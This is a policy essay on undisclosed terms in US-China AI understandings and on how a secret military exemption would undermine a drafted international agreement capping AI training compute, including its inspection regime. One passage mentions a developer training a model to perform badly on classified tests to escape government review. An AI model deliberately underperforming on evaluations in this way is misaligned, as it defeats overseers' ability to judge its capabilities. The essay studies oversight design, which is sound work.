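Researchers have designed inspections for AI, but there is little to inspect yet because no governments have publicly agreed with one another to limit AI training. Governments' existing promises about AI are modest. The public can read most of what the United States and China have announced, which is seldom more than a few sentences. The main exception is an agreement on military decisions that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in November 2026, which does not appear in any published text.

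The lack of a published text does not prove that a secret annex exists. The governments may have withheld a written text, agreed only orally, or not agreed at all.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* records that the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The two sides never met again in that format.

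Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the statement, and China's summary of the meeting repeated it, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a Vietnamese report. In 2026 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

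The Lima statement is public, and both governments acknowledge it. It commits them politically to a restraint, and nothing suggests that they meant it to be legally binding. It does not specify whether software may recommend a nuclear strike or how long a leader must have to consider the advice. If Biden and Xi had privately settled such questions, their answers would be undisclosed terms, but there is no evidence that they did.

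### The Beijing summit of May 2026

President Trump visited Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. The official record contains no signed AI pact, although some reports have mentioned one. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and the reopening of China's market to American beef, but does not mention AI. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reported that the leaders had signed nothing on AI. When asked what guardrails he had discussed, Trump answered, "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time".

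世界新聞網's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話* reported that China's foreign ministry said on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. Shortly after the summit, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the United States had issued no similar statement.

In May, the Chinese ministry announced the dialogue in its briefings, but the American government did not mention it. The dialogue was hardly an undisclosed term, since anyone who followed those briefings knew of it. Both governments confirmed it four months later, so the American silence had not meant that the Chinese announcement was false.

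### The dialogue and the incident channel

Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, and this time both governments published lists of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, and 成, in *中方公布中美達成8點成果共識 涉及貿易、伊朗、人工智能等議題*, gives the eight Chinese points in full. On AI they nearly match:

- **The dialogue.** Both lists describe a dialogue to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits.
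- **The next meeting.** The American list promised it by November 2026, and the Chinese list promised it in November.
- **Incidents.** Both governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.
- **The name.** According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list has no such point and uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI throughout.

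China's foreign ministry said afterwards that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. The White House had announced the name as a joint decision, but China treated it as an American preference. The name matters little, but the episode is a reason to be careful with claims that only one side makes about what the two leaders agreed.

Other official statements gave some of the details. China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the two countries' trade talks, would run the dialogue and had already held a first session (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The two men had discussed a system for reporting major AI incidents serious enough to be national security matters on 20 September, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战*. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said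 he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

Nobody has published operating rules for the incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that the public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The statements also do not specify whether either government has to use it. Bessent said each side should be able to send prompt warnings, which is weaker than a duty to send them.

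If officials have privately agreed, for example, that each government must report within 24 hours any AI system that escapes its developer's control, that duty is an undisclosed term. If they are still arguing about what counts as an incident, the channel is unfinished. The second explanation seems more likely, because the two governments had announced the channel less than two months earlier. Publishing the reporting threshold once they agree on one would do little harm, since both governments would know it anyway. But the alerts themselves could describe a weakness that hackers might exploit, so there would be good reason to keep them confidential, as with the data that nuclear inspectors collect.

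The Chinese report of the September summit also said that the two countries' armed forces would soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication. Officers might well use such an arrangement after an accident involving a military AI system. If the memorandum is non-binding and the Pentagon concludes it under its own authority, the State Department will not have to report it to Congress.

### What the two sides said after Shenzhen

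Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

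The Chinese account came from the state news agency, Xinhua. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) translates Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should cooperate against the security risks of AI and keep the technology "under human control". According to the Taiwanese 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

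Trump told NBC on the day of the meeting that both leaders favoured at least some minimum limits on the technology. When asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but he gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

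| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans take part in any military decision AI makes | AI stays under human control, with no mention of the military |
| Major military action | AI may not act on its own | Nothing |
| Limits on AI in general | Joint guardrails will follow, still undefined | The two countries should coordinate to prevent AI's risks |
| Who committed to it | Both presidents | Xi said what the two countries should do |
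| Next step | No date or procedure | An action plan for the whole relationship, with no stated AI content |

Bessent's own wording also changed later in the interview, when he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Requiring humans to take part in any military decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target, but if they must take part only in launching a major operation, a general could order the attack and leave every later choice to machines.

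Even the broader wording leaves much unspecified. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour would still count as "involved" in each of them. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

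### Did Trump and Xi agree on military AI?

The Chinese account does not contradict Bessent's. A promise that AI will stay under human control could cover military decisions, and Bessent may have been describing what that promise meant for the armed forces. Xi may also have accepted the military promise in conversation, and his government may have preferred not to announce it. China had announced the AI dialogue in May while the United States said nothing, and the dialogue turned out to be real.

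It seems more likely, though, that Bessent turned a general remark into a specific commitment. Trump's comment about definitions and the earlier confusion over "super intelligence" both fit that explanation. The officials named as attending the talks included the two foreign ministers and several trade and finance officials, but neither defence minister. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also issued a written declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). If Trump and Xi had agreed on a sentence about AI, they could have put it in writing during the same visit.

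A cabinet member announced the alleged promise on television, so its existence is not secret, but outsiders have neither a text nor China's confirmation. The promise would add a much wider restraint than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. Nobody has suggested that it is legally binding. It resembles Japan's spoken promise about Shantung in 1919, which is known mainly from an American participant's account.

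If the promise is real, it is weak because it is unwritten. China could deny it, or a later American president could adopt Bessent's narrower wording, without contradicting a published text. Congress might never receive a text either, because the Case Act may not require officials to write down a non-binding spoken promise. An easy remedy would be for each government to publish the agreed sentence, following the example of the Lima statement.

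### AI chips for China

Governments grant export licences to companies, so a licence is not normally a term of an agreement between governments. It becomes one if a government grants it in exchange for another government's promise. This distinction is hard to apply to American sales of AI chips to China, because Trump has handled the chips and the wider trade talks together.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. He said he had discussed this with Xi Jinping, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). The H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia could already sell there. The Commerce Department published general licensing conditions in January 2026. They include a cap on sales to China at half of Nvidia's US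 sales, testing of the chips by an independent laboratory, and a ban on military use.

The individual licences are known mainly from the press. The Next Web, citing CNBC, reported in May that the department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in total. None had yet been delivered. American law generally keeps licence applications confidential to protect companies' business secrets. That is a reasonable reason to hide what one buyer ordered, but a weaker reason to hide the total, which would show how much computing power the United States was willing to sell to a rival.

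American officials have given conflicting accounts of whether chips were part of the bargaining in Beijing. Fudan University recorded that the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called export controls "not a major topic of discussion", and that Trump at first said the issue "didn't come up". The Next Web reported that Trump told journalists on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed the H200 chip.

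Either a hidden bargain or careless talk could explain these contradictions, but China's behaviour points to careless talk. Its government discouraged firms from buying the H200, and in November Bessent described a "paucity" of orders. A government that had made concessions to get the chips would presumably have let its companies buy them. The United States also tightened its rules on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, to stop Chinese firms from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Bessent expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports. None of this rules out a private assurance, but there is no good evidence of one.

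### AI chips for the Gulf states

The agreement on AI that the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025 is closer to an ordinary case of undisclosed terms, because the two governments plainly made a bargain. According to a White House fact sheet summarising it, the Emirates would finance American data centres at least as large as those built in the Emirates and strengthen their rules against passing American technology to others. The fact sheet did not give the number of chips the Emirates would receive, but Reuters reported from unnamed sources that a preliminary agreement allowed 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

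In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had authorised the sale of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwells to each of two companies, the Emirati firm G42 and the Saudi firm Humain. G42's allowance is 7 per cent of the annual number that Reuters had reported for the Emirates. Without the agreement's text, outsiders cannot tell whether the larger figure was a commitment, a limit or a goal, or exactly what security measures the Emirates accepted in return.

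In May 2025 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, complained that there was no clarity about how the Gulf states would keep the chips out of Chinese hands. He was objecting partly to the secrecy, and a published list of safeguards could have answered that complaint. He also objected to selling the H200 to China, but more disclosure would not have satisfied him there, because he called the sale itself "dangerous". In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress review exports of advanced chips to China and other adversaries much as it reviews arms sales. Members would see the main terms of a sale before the chips left the country, but the bill would not by itself give them the text of an agreement with the Emirates.

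### A military understanding that the public can read

The United States has also joined a multilateral Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It is non-binding, like the promise Bessent described, but the State Department reported it to Congress under the Case Act and published it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department posts the texts of such instruments in downloadable files sorted by month, and its legal justifications on a separate website. Readers who know where to look can compare the government's description of the understanding with the text itself.

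The State Department cited the president's power to conduct diplomacy as its authority for the understanding, so the Case Act's exclusion for defence and intelligence agencies did not apply, despite the military subject. Whether the public can read an agreement can therefore depend on which officials conclude it and under what authority.

The understanding is also evidence against the idea that military AI is too sensitive for published promises, since governments can publicly state a general rule about human responsibility without revealing anything about a particular weapon. They may have more to hide when they agree on which systems the rule covers, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua suggested that the Shenzhen talks had gone into that much detail.

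### The unpublished American testing framework

More appears to have been withheld about a domestic arrangement in the United States than about the US-China talks. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a system for reviewing the most capable AI models before their release. On 4 August the White House presented the system to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

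The arrangement is between a government and companies, so its contents are not undisclosed terms in the sense used for agreements between states, but they raise similar problems. Its existence is public, and companies take part voluntarily. Press accounts describe a review of up to 30 days, during which the government would hold the model in a secure environment and the developer's staff would have limited access to it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a risk to national security, but a source told Nolan that it does not clearly define either condition. It appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download.

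The public cannot see the framework's terms, and some companies know more about them than others. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and smaller developers cannot easily tell whether a future model will fall under it. They also do not know which "trusted partners" will get early access to the strongest models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington non-profit, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to give the task to a civilian agency, wanted the rulebook somewhere "it can be seen and questioned".

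The administration has a reasonable case for hiding some of this. Trump's order allowed officials to classify the tests used to decide which models are covered, and a developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape review. But the public also cannot read the length of the review, the general definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing trusted partners, and this argument does not apply to those terms.

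ThePrint reported that the criteria were still unpublished shortly before the US-China talks in September. In the same article, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said Chinese officials had expressed concern about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models sufficiently. An unpublished framework does little to reassure them. If the exchange of testing methods that Bessent announced in November goes ahead before the administration publishes its criteria, Chinese officials could learn how the United States tests its models before most American developers do.

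## What undisclosed terms would do to an agreement on advanced AI

Governments' promises about AI so far require little, so a hidden term could not weaken them much. An agreement that capped AI training would require far more, and a secret exemption could do real damage. No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted one in enough detail to test this claim.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

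*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as an AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium based partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

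The newer draft limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

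These limits are strict enough that they would have prohibited the Chinese company DeepSeek from training its V3 model, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained above the limit by mid-2025, but nobody could improve them much.

To enforce the limits, members would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared sites open to inspection. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

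A cap on compute alone is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training, on training spread across many small sites and on better AI chips. Officials would classify each restricted line of research as prohibited or allowed under monitoring. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and auditors would work inside some organisations.

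An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, would coordinate the inspections, and either council member could veto the body's decisions.

The technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or produces. Other members are entitled to much less. They may get summaries of tests on models, and the council may share sensitive information with governments it invites to its discussions. The director-general may tell all members or the public more if this might reduce the risk of human extinction. To protect companies' secrets, the technical body's staff would read training code and data under supervision, and inspectors could not remove any data.

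### A secret exemption for military models

Suppose the United States and China sign this agreement and, in the same week, sign a secret annex that lets each of them train military models with up to 10²⁵ FLOP. They don't tell the other members or the technical body. They might have done this because their generals refused to accept the public limit and each government preferred an exemption with a ceiling to no agreement.

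The annex's limit is ten times the public limit for new models, but the gap could be wider for existing models because the draft defines "training" to include further training. If the annex uses the word in the same sense, each government could also use 10²⁵ FLOP to improve a powerful model it already has, a hundred times the public limit for such work. The negotiators might not notice this, just as Kissinger did not at first notice the loophole in his 1972 Interpretation.

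The exempt training would be fairly easy to hide. By the draft's figures, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days, and 1,000 could do it in about four months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 chips but are unsure whether the agencies could find one with 1,000.

Other clauses in the draft could help hide the annex. Foreign inspectors may get less physical access at sites important to national security. The technical body may also authorise otherwise banned training for activities that the director-general considers safe, such as work on medical technology. It does not have to publish these authorisations, whereas a formal amendment must go to every member with an explanation. The United States and China could therefore try to disguise their exemption as a technical decision, although they would have to tell the director-general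 about the annex.

### Inspectors with the wrong limit

While the annex stays secret, it would first cause trouble for the inspectors:

1. Inspectors judge a training run by comparing its size with the limit they know.
2. The annex makes the real limit at some military sites ten times higher.
3. Inspectors who enter those sites will report permitted runs as violations, and inspectors kept out cannot tell a permitted run from a forbidden one.
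4. In both cases, other members can no longer rely on the inspectors' findings.

For example, an inspector might find evidence of a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at an American military site. The technical body would pass the report to officials in Washington and Beijing, who would know that an undisclosed term allowed the run and would do nothing. The inspector would learn that reports about powerful states lead to no action, and might be less careful with the next one.

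Keeping inspectors out would create a problem for the two governments themselves. China would want to know that the American programme had stopped at 10²⁵ FLOP and not gone on to 10²⁶, but the inspectors who could have checked would not be allowed in. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI systems kept secret for internal use are harder to monitor than released ones. They also advise against putting AI data centres on the same sites as sensitive military installations, but the annex would encourage governments to do so.

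The best objection is that the two governments could tell a few trusted inspectors about the annex. These inspectors would apply the right limit and could check both ceilings. That would largely solve the problem between the United States and China, but it would make matters worse for everyone else, because the inspectors would have to sign reports they knew to be misleading.

### States and legislatures that agreed to something else

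Other governments would join on the basis of the published text. Their complaint can be put as follows:

1. A state gives up large-scale training because it believes that every other member has done the same.
2. The United States and China have privately kept the right to train larger models for their armed forces.
3. Some states would have refused to join, or asked for something in return, had they known.
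4. Those states have therefore not really consented to the agreement they are in.

To leave, a state would also have to give up its large groups of chips. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must hand the chips over to the council's control or permanently disable them.

A defender of the annex could reply that these states are still better off. If superintelligence might kill everyone, a world in which two armed forces stop at 10²⁵ FLOP is much safer than one with no limit. The draft also openly favors the United States and China by giving them a veto and all the inspection data, and a government willing to accept that might not have minded the exemption.

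I find this plausible for some states, but it is an argument for asking them.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty openly allows five states to have nuclear weapons, and the other states could bargain over that inequality because it was written into the treaty.

Legislatures would be in a similar position. If the president submitted the agreement to the US Senate, senators would vote on a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the Pentagon then concluded the annex as a non-binding instrument, the Case Act would not require anyone to report it to Congress.

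Congress might also override the exemption without knowing about it. The draft requires each member to make the ban effective at home, and Congress could do this by outlawing all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, including by the armed forces. The president would then have to reveal the annex, break the law or give up the exemption while China kept its own. Congress similarly overrode the Hyde Park promise in 1946, unaware that it existed.

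### Companies that know the real terms

The annex would be less secret from some companies than from the public:

1. The armed forces would probably hire AI companies to train the exempt models, so those companies would learn of the exemption.
2. Their engineers would gain experience with training runs that the law denied to competitors.
3. Competitors and voters could not object to an advantage that they did not know about.

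Developers value this kind of knowledge. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a group that tests AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers advance faster.

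A company with an exempt contract would also have an unfair advantage in public debate. Its experts could tell a parliamentary committee that 10²⁴ FLOP was a safe and sufficient limit while their colleagues trained a model with ten times that much compute.

The commercial advantage is probably the least serious of these risks. Governments already give defence contractors secret work that teaches them things their competitors don't know, and they could forbid a contractor to use the exempt models or methods in its products. But a rule against using what engineers have learned is hard to enforce, especially if the regulator does not know about the contract, and it would not correct the misleading advice to legislators.

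### A secret limit that goes stale

A limit that was sensible when negotiators chose it can soon become too generous:

1. Governments limit compute in order to limit what models can do.
2. Developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of compute.
3. Someone therefore has to lower the limit from time to time.
4. Few people can notice that a secret limit needs lowering, and the technical body cannot revise a limit it has never heard of.
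5. A secret limit will therefore tend to allow more dangerous models than its negotiators intended.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP after *t* years can do what would have taken 10²⁵ × 3ᵗ FLOP with first-year methods. After three years that is 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the exemption, with its wording unchanged, is in effect 27 times as large.

Recent evidence suggests that AI's abilities are growing faster than they used to. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report, finds that models' time horizons now double about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly in software. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. At that pace, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, so a model with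 a horizon of 27 hours would have a successor a year later with a horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

Developers have also been using more compute, so this tenfold growth does not measure what a fixed amount of compute can achieve. But extra compute does not seem to explain the recent acceleration. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier and ruled out more computing power as the main cause. METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than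 it did from 2022 through 2025.

The reliability of METR's trend is disputed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed it to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, which would mean that time horizons grow roughly 8 to 13 times a year, but the estimates of the horizons were much less certain.

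Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the tasks are tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate inside the company, on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. That suggests a horizon of a few hours on real research, far below 27 hours. Naam is probably right that nobody should read METR's figures as a forecast for ordinary work. Still, the success rate doubled in seven months, which is a reason not to leave a limit unchanged for years.

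A better objection is that the agreement would itself slow this progress by restricting the research behind it, and that public limits also become outdated. Both points are true, but the draft has ways to correct a public limit. The technical body can test models from declared training runs to see whether the limits need changing, and in an emergency the director-general can lower a limit immediately for 30 days. Because the exempt runs are undeclared, these tests would miss the largest new models in the world. The armed forces conducting these runs might also continue the restricted research, in which case progress would slow least in the programs that nobody monitors.

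Negotiators could try to limit something that goes out of date more slowly than compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which falls when training methods improve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea for Anthropic but noted that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A military programme could comply with a secret limit on loss and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning.

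### After a leak

Suppose that two years later an engineer at an exempt American site tells the government of a third member state about the site. The draft protects people who report violations to any member and cancels contracts that would silence them. The third state asks for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The council must approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States can block it.

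The draft then becomes dangerous for the states that led it. It presumes that any training above the limit is aimed at superintelligence unless the technical body authorised it. The United States and China authorised each other's training without the technical body's knowledge, so the presumption applies to them. Any member with credible evidence of such training may take "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyber attacks and military strikes on AI hardware, and the other members agree not to treat these as provocation. Few governments would bomb an American data centre, but some might sabotage one, and they could cite the agreement as justification.

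A state that felt cheated could argue that fraud had induced its consent, or it could withdraw and lose its chips. Most members would probably respond more quietly. They might stay in the agreement and secretly train larger models themselves, on the grounds that the leading states had done so first.

The inspectors' past work would also lose much of its value. Even if they had correctly cleared hundreds of sites, other governments would wonder which findings depended on unpublished rules. US officials who had assured senators that the limit applied to everyone would face the questions Kissinger faced in 1974. Companies that had kept to the public limit would ask for the same exemption their competitors had received.

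Publishing the annex might then be the two governments' best defence, because only the text could show that they had agreed on a ceiling. France and Belgium were in a similar position with their secret accord in the 1920s. But by the time the two governments published theirs, many people would suspect a second annex.

### What governments could reasonably keep secret

An agreement on AI would still need some secrets, most clearly a detailed list of prohibited research. If officials discovered that a certain method cut the cost of training a hundredfold, naming it in a published list of bans would show everyone what to try. A secret list would be an undisclosed term, because it would determine what members had promised to forbid.

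But researchers cannot obey a rule they do not know. The draft partly solves this by letting them ask officials whether a project is allowed. For training runs above 10²² FLOP, the list of approved methods is a better solution. Governments could publish it safely because it would contain only methods they considered acceptable, and a developer could comply without seeing what was banned.

Governments would also have to protect model weights. The technical body could ask for copies of models during and after monitored training, which would make it an attractive target for thieves, so it should not publish where it keeps them or how it guards them. AI companies would probably oppose any agreement without such protection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons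 Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Even voluntary disclosure can put a company at a disadvantage. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing his company's loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its position. Most of this is data or security procedure, though, and can be protected without a hidden exemption.

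The hardest case is a concession that a leader cannot make in public. China's leader might agree to close a military AI project if nobody announced that he had done so under American pressure, much as Kennedy secretly agreed to remove the Jupiter missiles. Such a promise would be fulfilled quickly, and it would make the agreement stricter than it looked without harming any other member. The exemption for military models, by contrast, would last as long as the agreement and loosen a limit that others relied on, and successive administrations would have to defend it.

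The one serious argument for hiding the exemption is that if the United States and China published it, India, France or Russia might demand the same, and the limit could collapse. Secrecy might then be necessary to have any limit. But this argument assumes that the other states would object strongly to the real terms, which is also why deceiving them would be so harmful if they found out. The two governments would be safer offering something in return for an open exemption, such as access to computing power, and accepting a smaller exemption if that failed.

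### A clause against secret obligations

The draft could include a declaration that no member has any understanding with another, written or spoken, binding or not, that changes a limit in the agreement, except those on a published list. It currently has no such clause. Without the words "binding or not", the two governments could put their exemption in a non-binding memorandum.

A clause of this kind could not stop two governments determined to break it. The League of Nations' rule on unregistered treaties had the same weakness. The council would also have to agree that a violation had occurred, and the United States and China could each veto that finding.

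The clause making unlisted exemptions void might still work better than the League's rule did against alliances. The American armed forces could use the exemption safely only as long as China did not complain. China could accuse the United States of a violation whenever relations worsened, though it would have to explain its own part in the deal. Each government would therefore have leverage over the other. Officials who had to sign the declaration every year might also hesitate to sign a false one.

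### Publishing the existence of every annex

Governments can admit that a document exists without publishing it. As Scher and colleagues note, the 1991 START I treaty on nuclear weapons included a classified agreement on exchanging the coordinates and plans of weapons sites. Anyone could learn from the treaty that this agreement existed and what it was about.

A public list of annexes should give each one's title and subject and show whether it changes a limit or exempts anyone. Under a comparable arrangement with METR, Anthropic could remove confidential information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information.

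That experience also shows the limits of listing hidden documents. METR could tell readers how much was missing, but as Rodriguez reports, they still had to rely on METR's judgement more than it would have liked. A list is most useful when the hidden document contains technical detail and least useful when it contains the main bargain. For the military exemption, though, one line stating that an annex on military training changed the limit in Article IV would be enough for other governments to know what to ask before they joined. The United States and China would probably leave the annex off the list for that reason, so the agreement also needs the clause against secret obligations.

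### Review by a cleared committee

Someone outside the negotiations should compare each secret annex with the public text. Deeks's proposal that officials justify classified decisions to colleagues would help, but a committee of legislators with security clearances would be more independent. It would need technical staff, since a lawyer might miss the difference between a limit on training new models and a limit on further training of existing ones. The committee could publish a short finding on whether any annex loosened a public limit.

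Intelligence agencies commonly forbid passing on shared information without the supplier's consent. Scher and colleagues suggest such practices as a model for protecting what inspectors learn, but observe that this rule can keep information even from oversight bodies. If the coalition also applied the rule to its annexes, China could prevent American legislators from reading an annex that bound their own country. The members should therefore consent in advance, in the main agreement, to review by each other's committees.

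National committees would not protect states that had no part in the annex. The draft already lets the council show sensitive information to governments that the council selects. The other members could instead choose a few representatives to read every annex. More readers would increase the risk of a leak, which is acceptable when the annex grants an exemption but perhaps not when it lists dangerous methods. For those lists, the representatives could read a description of each ban's scope without the technical details.

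### Fixed dates for disclosure

A secret annex should also have a date on which it expires or becomes public. Ten years might be reasonable for a nuclear agreement, but AI changes too quickly for that. The draft calls for a review conference every three years. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow about a thousandfold between conferences. Even if the pace under the agreement were far slower, an exemption could easily remain in force after the reasons for it no longer applied.

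An exemption from a training limit could therefore expire after six months unless both governments renewed it, with a new technical assessment each time. On METR's trend, horizons would grow about threefold between renewals, which leaves some chance of noticing a problem before it becomes severe. The governments could publish each expired version a year or two later, while most of the officials who approved it were still in office.

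Publishing the list of prohibited research on the same timetable would be reckless. A method that makes superintelligence cheap to build would still be dangerous after two years, and faster chips could make it more so. On the fixed date, officials should review each entry and publish only those that no longer reveal anything dangerous.
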